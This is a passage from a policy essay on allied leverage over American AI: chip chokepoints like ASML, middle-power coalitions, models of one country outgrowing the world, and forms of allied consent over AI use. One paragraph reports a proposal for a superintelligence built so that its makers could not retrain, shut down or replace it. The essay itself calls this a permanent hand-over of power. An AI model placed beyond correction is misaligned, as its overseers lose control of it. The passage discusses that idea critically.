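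The calculation leaves out what the allies would lose from an embargo and from American retaliation, and those losses largely determine whether they would withhold anything. One of the former officials Dylan interviewed about ASML imagined the two governments retaliating in turn and said "it's hard to see the Dutch winning out". An American president who agreed would put the chance of a Dutch embargo close to zero, however long it took to replace ASML's machines. He would put it higher if the Dutch feared the American action more than losing their largest company.

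The replacement time can also shorten once an ally makes a threat. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). An ally that uses its leverage once may therefore have less of it the next time.

The calculation also omits other factors that would strengthen the allies' position. During a close race with China, a year without new chips might hurt the United States far more than their price suggests. The calculation also assigns no value to the alliance itself, which Biden's officials gave as their main reason for not coercing the Dutch sooner.

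### Joint bargaining and its difficulties

Most advice to middle powers begins with what they supply that other countries cannot easily replace. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, would tell European leaders to give up the "pipe dream" of total independence. The analyst would have them strengthen companies such as ASML and the British chip designer Arm, and use those companies to bargain for the AI models they want.

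Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks a country can specialise like this, align with one superpower, share resources with other middle powers, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. A country that specialises has to guess which part of the supply chain will matter and then keep control of it, as Britain failed to do when Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014. Aligning is quicker and cheaper, but leaves a country with few options if its patron's priorities change. Hedging requires much technical skill and may make every supplier suspicious.

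Acting with Japan and South Korea would do the most to strengthen the weak Dutch position, because Washington would have to replace lithography machines, photoresist and memory all at once and could not isolate one small country so easily. Liu argues that small coalitions of countries with different strengths could distribute leverage evenly enough to deter a superpower from coercing them.

Leicht considers the most ambitious version, in which the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan would build a leading model of their own. He estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and require roughly 3 million advanced Nvidia chips. He guesses that every six months of delay would add at least another $100 billion. The group would have to use its semiconductor companies as leverage to make Washington allow the sale of the chips. Leicht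 thinks these countries could afford the project but does not expect it to happen. Britain, Japan and South Korea still have fairly good relations with Washington and would be tempted to make separate deals. The United States could also retaliate in unrelated areas, such as tariffs or intelligence for Ukraine.

He prefers a smaller bargain, in which a country would help an American company build a large data centre quickly and the company would promise that country the same models it sells at home. He would rather rely on contracts with companies than on agreements with Washington, which brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. Companies that had invested abroad would then have a reason to lobby against new restrictions. He accepts that this would work better for ordinary commercial models than those Washington considers a security risk.

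Brookings also doubts European unity. Governments compete over where to put computing centres and whose companies should lead. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. The group has 24 signatories, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that members could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese organisation, but the draft did not name China, and its wording could also cover an independent group of allies. Nobody outside the department knew whether it would send the letter.

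Brookings notes that the United States depends on allied supplies but advises allies against using them as pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It hopes that mutual dependence will make everyone more restrained. Most allies in the 1950s took much the same approach. It worked best when the president already feared losing them, as Eisenhower did in December 1953, and it would offer little protection against a president without that fear.

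### Could the leader outgrow its allies?

All these strategies assume that the United States will keep needing other countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which is explicitly speculative, examines how that need might end without a war or an embargo.

Economies have usually grown exponentially, doubling over roughly constant periods, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output and so still more workers. Growth would then accelerate. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

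Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster and its relative lead widens. With these equations, a country half the leader's size would only have doubled its output by the time the leader's became infinite. No real economy could follow the formula that far, and most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much at all.

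Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow all of them together, it would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks an American share that large is plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent.

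Even then the United States would need things it could not make, such as ASML's machines. Forethought replies that the United States might accept a temporary loss. If ending trade cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, the country would still have more than half of what remained. It could also separate from other economies gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate terms that preserved its lead. This matches the low-cost case in the worked example, where losing access to a chokepoint still hurts, but only briefly.

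Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and competing American companies would want to sell AI to them. A German manufacturer might use an American model to build robots in Germany, then use those robots to build more. To prevent this, Washington would have to block profitable sales by its own companies and exclude friendly democracies, which many Americans would dislike. Forethought concludes that a leading country would probably need a large, well-coordinated effort to outgrow the rest of the world.

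Forethought considers a joint effort by the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries more likely, since the allies and the United States already produce more than half of world output. Allies might welcome this, but success would remove the rivals that made them useful to the United States. Forethought notes that a majority of the winning group could then exclude the rest in the same way, though it thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this.

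Allies who wanted to withhold supplies would probably need to do so early. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, simulates two economies competing over AI that can do all human work. For runs in which the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, it tests what would have happened if the follower had restricted the leader's chips and infrastructure once the gap reached five to one. Where AI was speeding up its own development, even strong restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in only about 12 per cent of runs. Where the leader was pulling ahead through investment and wider use of AI, they prevented it in 93 per cent, though there were only about 80 such runs. Acting earlier helped most where AI was speeding up its own development.

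The follower in Sytsma's model is a rival, not a supplier, and the model leaves out alliances. He also had to guess at many of the numbers, so his percentages are model outputs rather than forecasts. Still, the timing is a problem for allies. They would need to act while the United States still looked like an ordinary partner, which is when an embargo would seem least justified.

### What a say over AI would mean

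Consent, consultation and information would all be harder to define for AI than for the bomb. A right of consent would be simplest where an ally hosted the system. For example, a government might allow a military data centre on its territory only if its own officers could shut it down. As with the British airfields, that right would not cover copies of the model running elsewhere.

Forethought proposes a much stronger restraint, designing superintelligence to refuse to help the United States attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The Quebec clause lasted only until Washington wanted to be rid of it, but this refusal is meant to hold even if Washington changes its mind. To be certain of that, Americans would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off, replace it or bomb its data centres. Forethought acknowledges that this would mean permanently handing political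 and military power to AI, which many Americans might consider insane. Allies would also find the refusal very hard to verify. And it would protect only the allies' own independence, whereas Attlee wanted a say over the use of the bomb against other people.

Governments would have to agree on which decisions require consultation. They could list a few large ones, such as giving AI control of a class of weapons or beginning a major cyberattack, but they would probably miss the gradual changes between these decisions. Washington could also say it had too little time to consult, as it did over nuclear weapons, and would have more reason to say so if the operation took seconds.

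Information is the smallest thing an ally can ask for, but it may be more useful for AI than it was for the bomb, because an ally cannot object to a use it has not noticed. Forethought suggests that allies press now to see the model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, for powerful systems used by the American government. An ally could then check whether a system was supposed to obey international law, for instance, but it would not know what officials were asking the system to do or whether it behaved as specified. Washington would give up little by agreeing, so this is probably the easiest of the three to obtain.

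Some allies would want more use of AI, as Chiang wanted the United States to use force over Quemoy. Fedorov offered Ukraine's battlefield data because, he said, "We must outperform Russia in every technological cycle." Ukraine hopes to get better autonomous drones in return, and it has much more to fear from Russia than from American AI. Many of the proposals for middle powers also focus on getting the best models, and Forethought wants comparable access for allied armed forces. Forethought also thinks allies might press for a pause in AI development if the United States seemed close to total dominance, but a government that relied on American AI in a war would have good reason to oppose a pause. As Steckler and Winter-Levy describe them, Ukraine's conditions on sharing its videos control who may keep the data but do not limit how anyone may use a drone trained on it.
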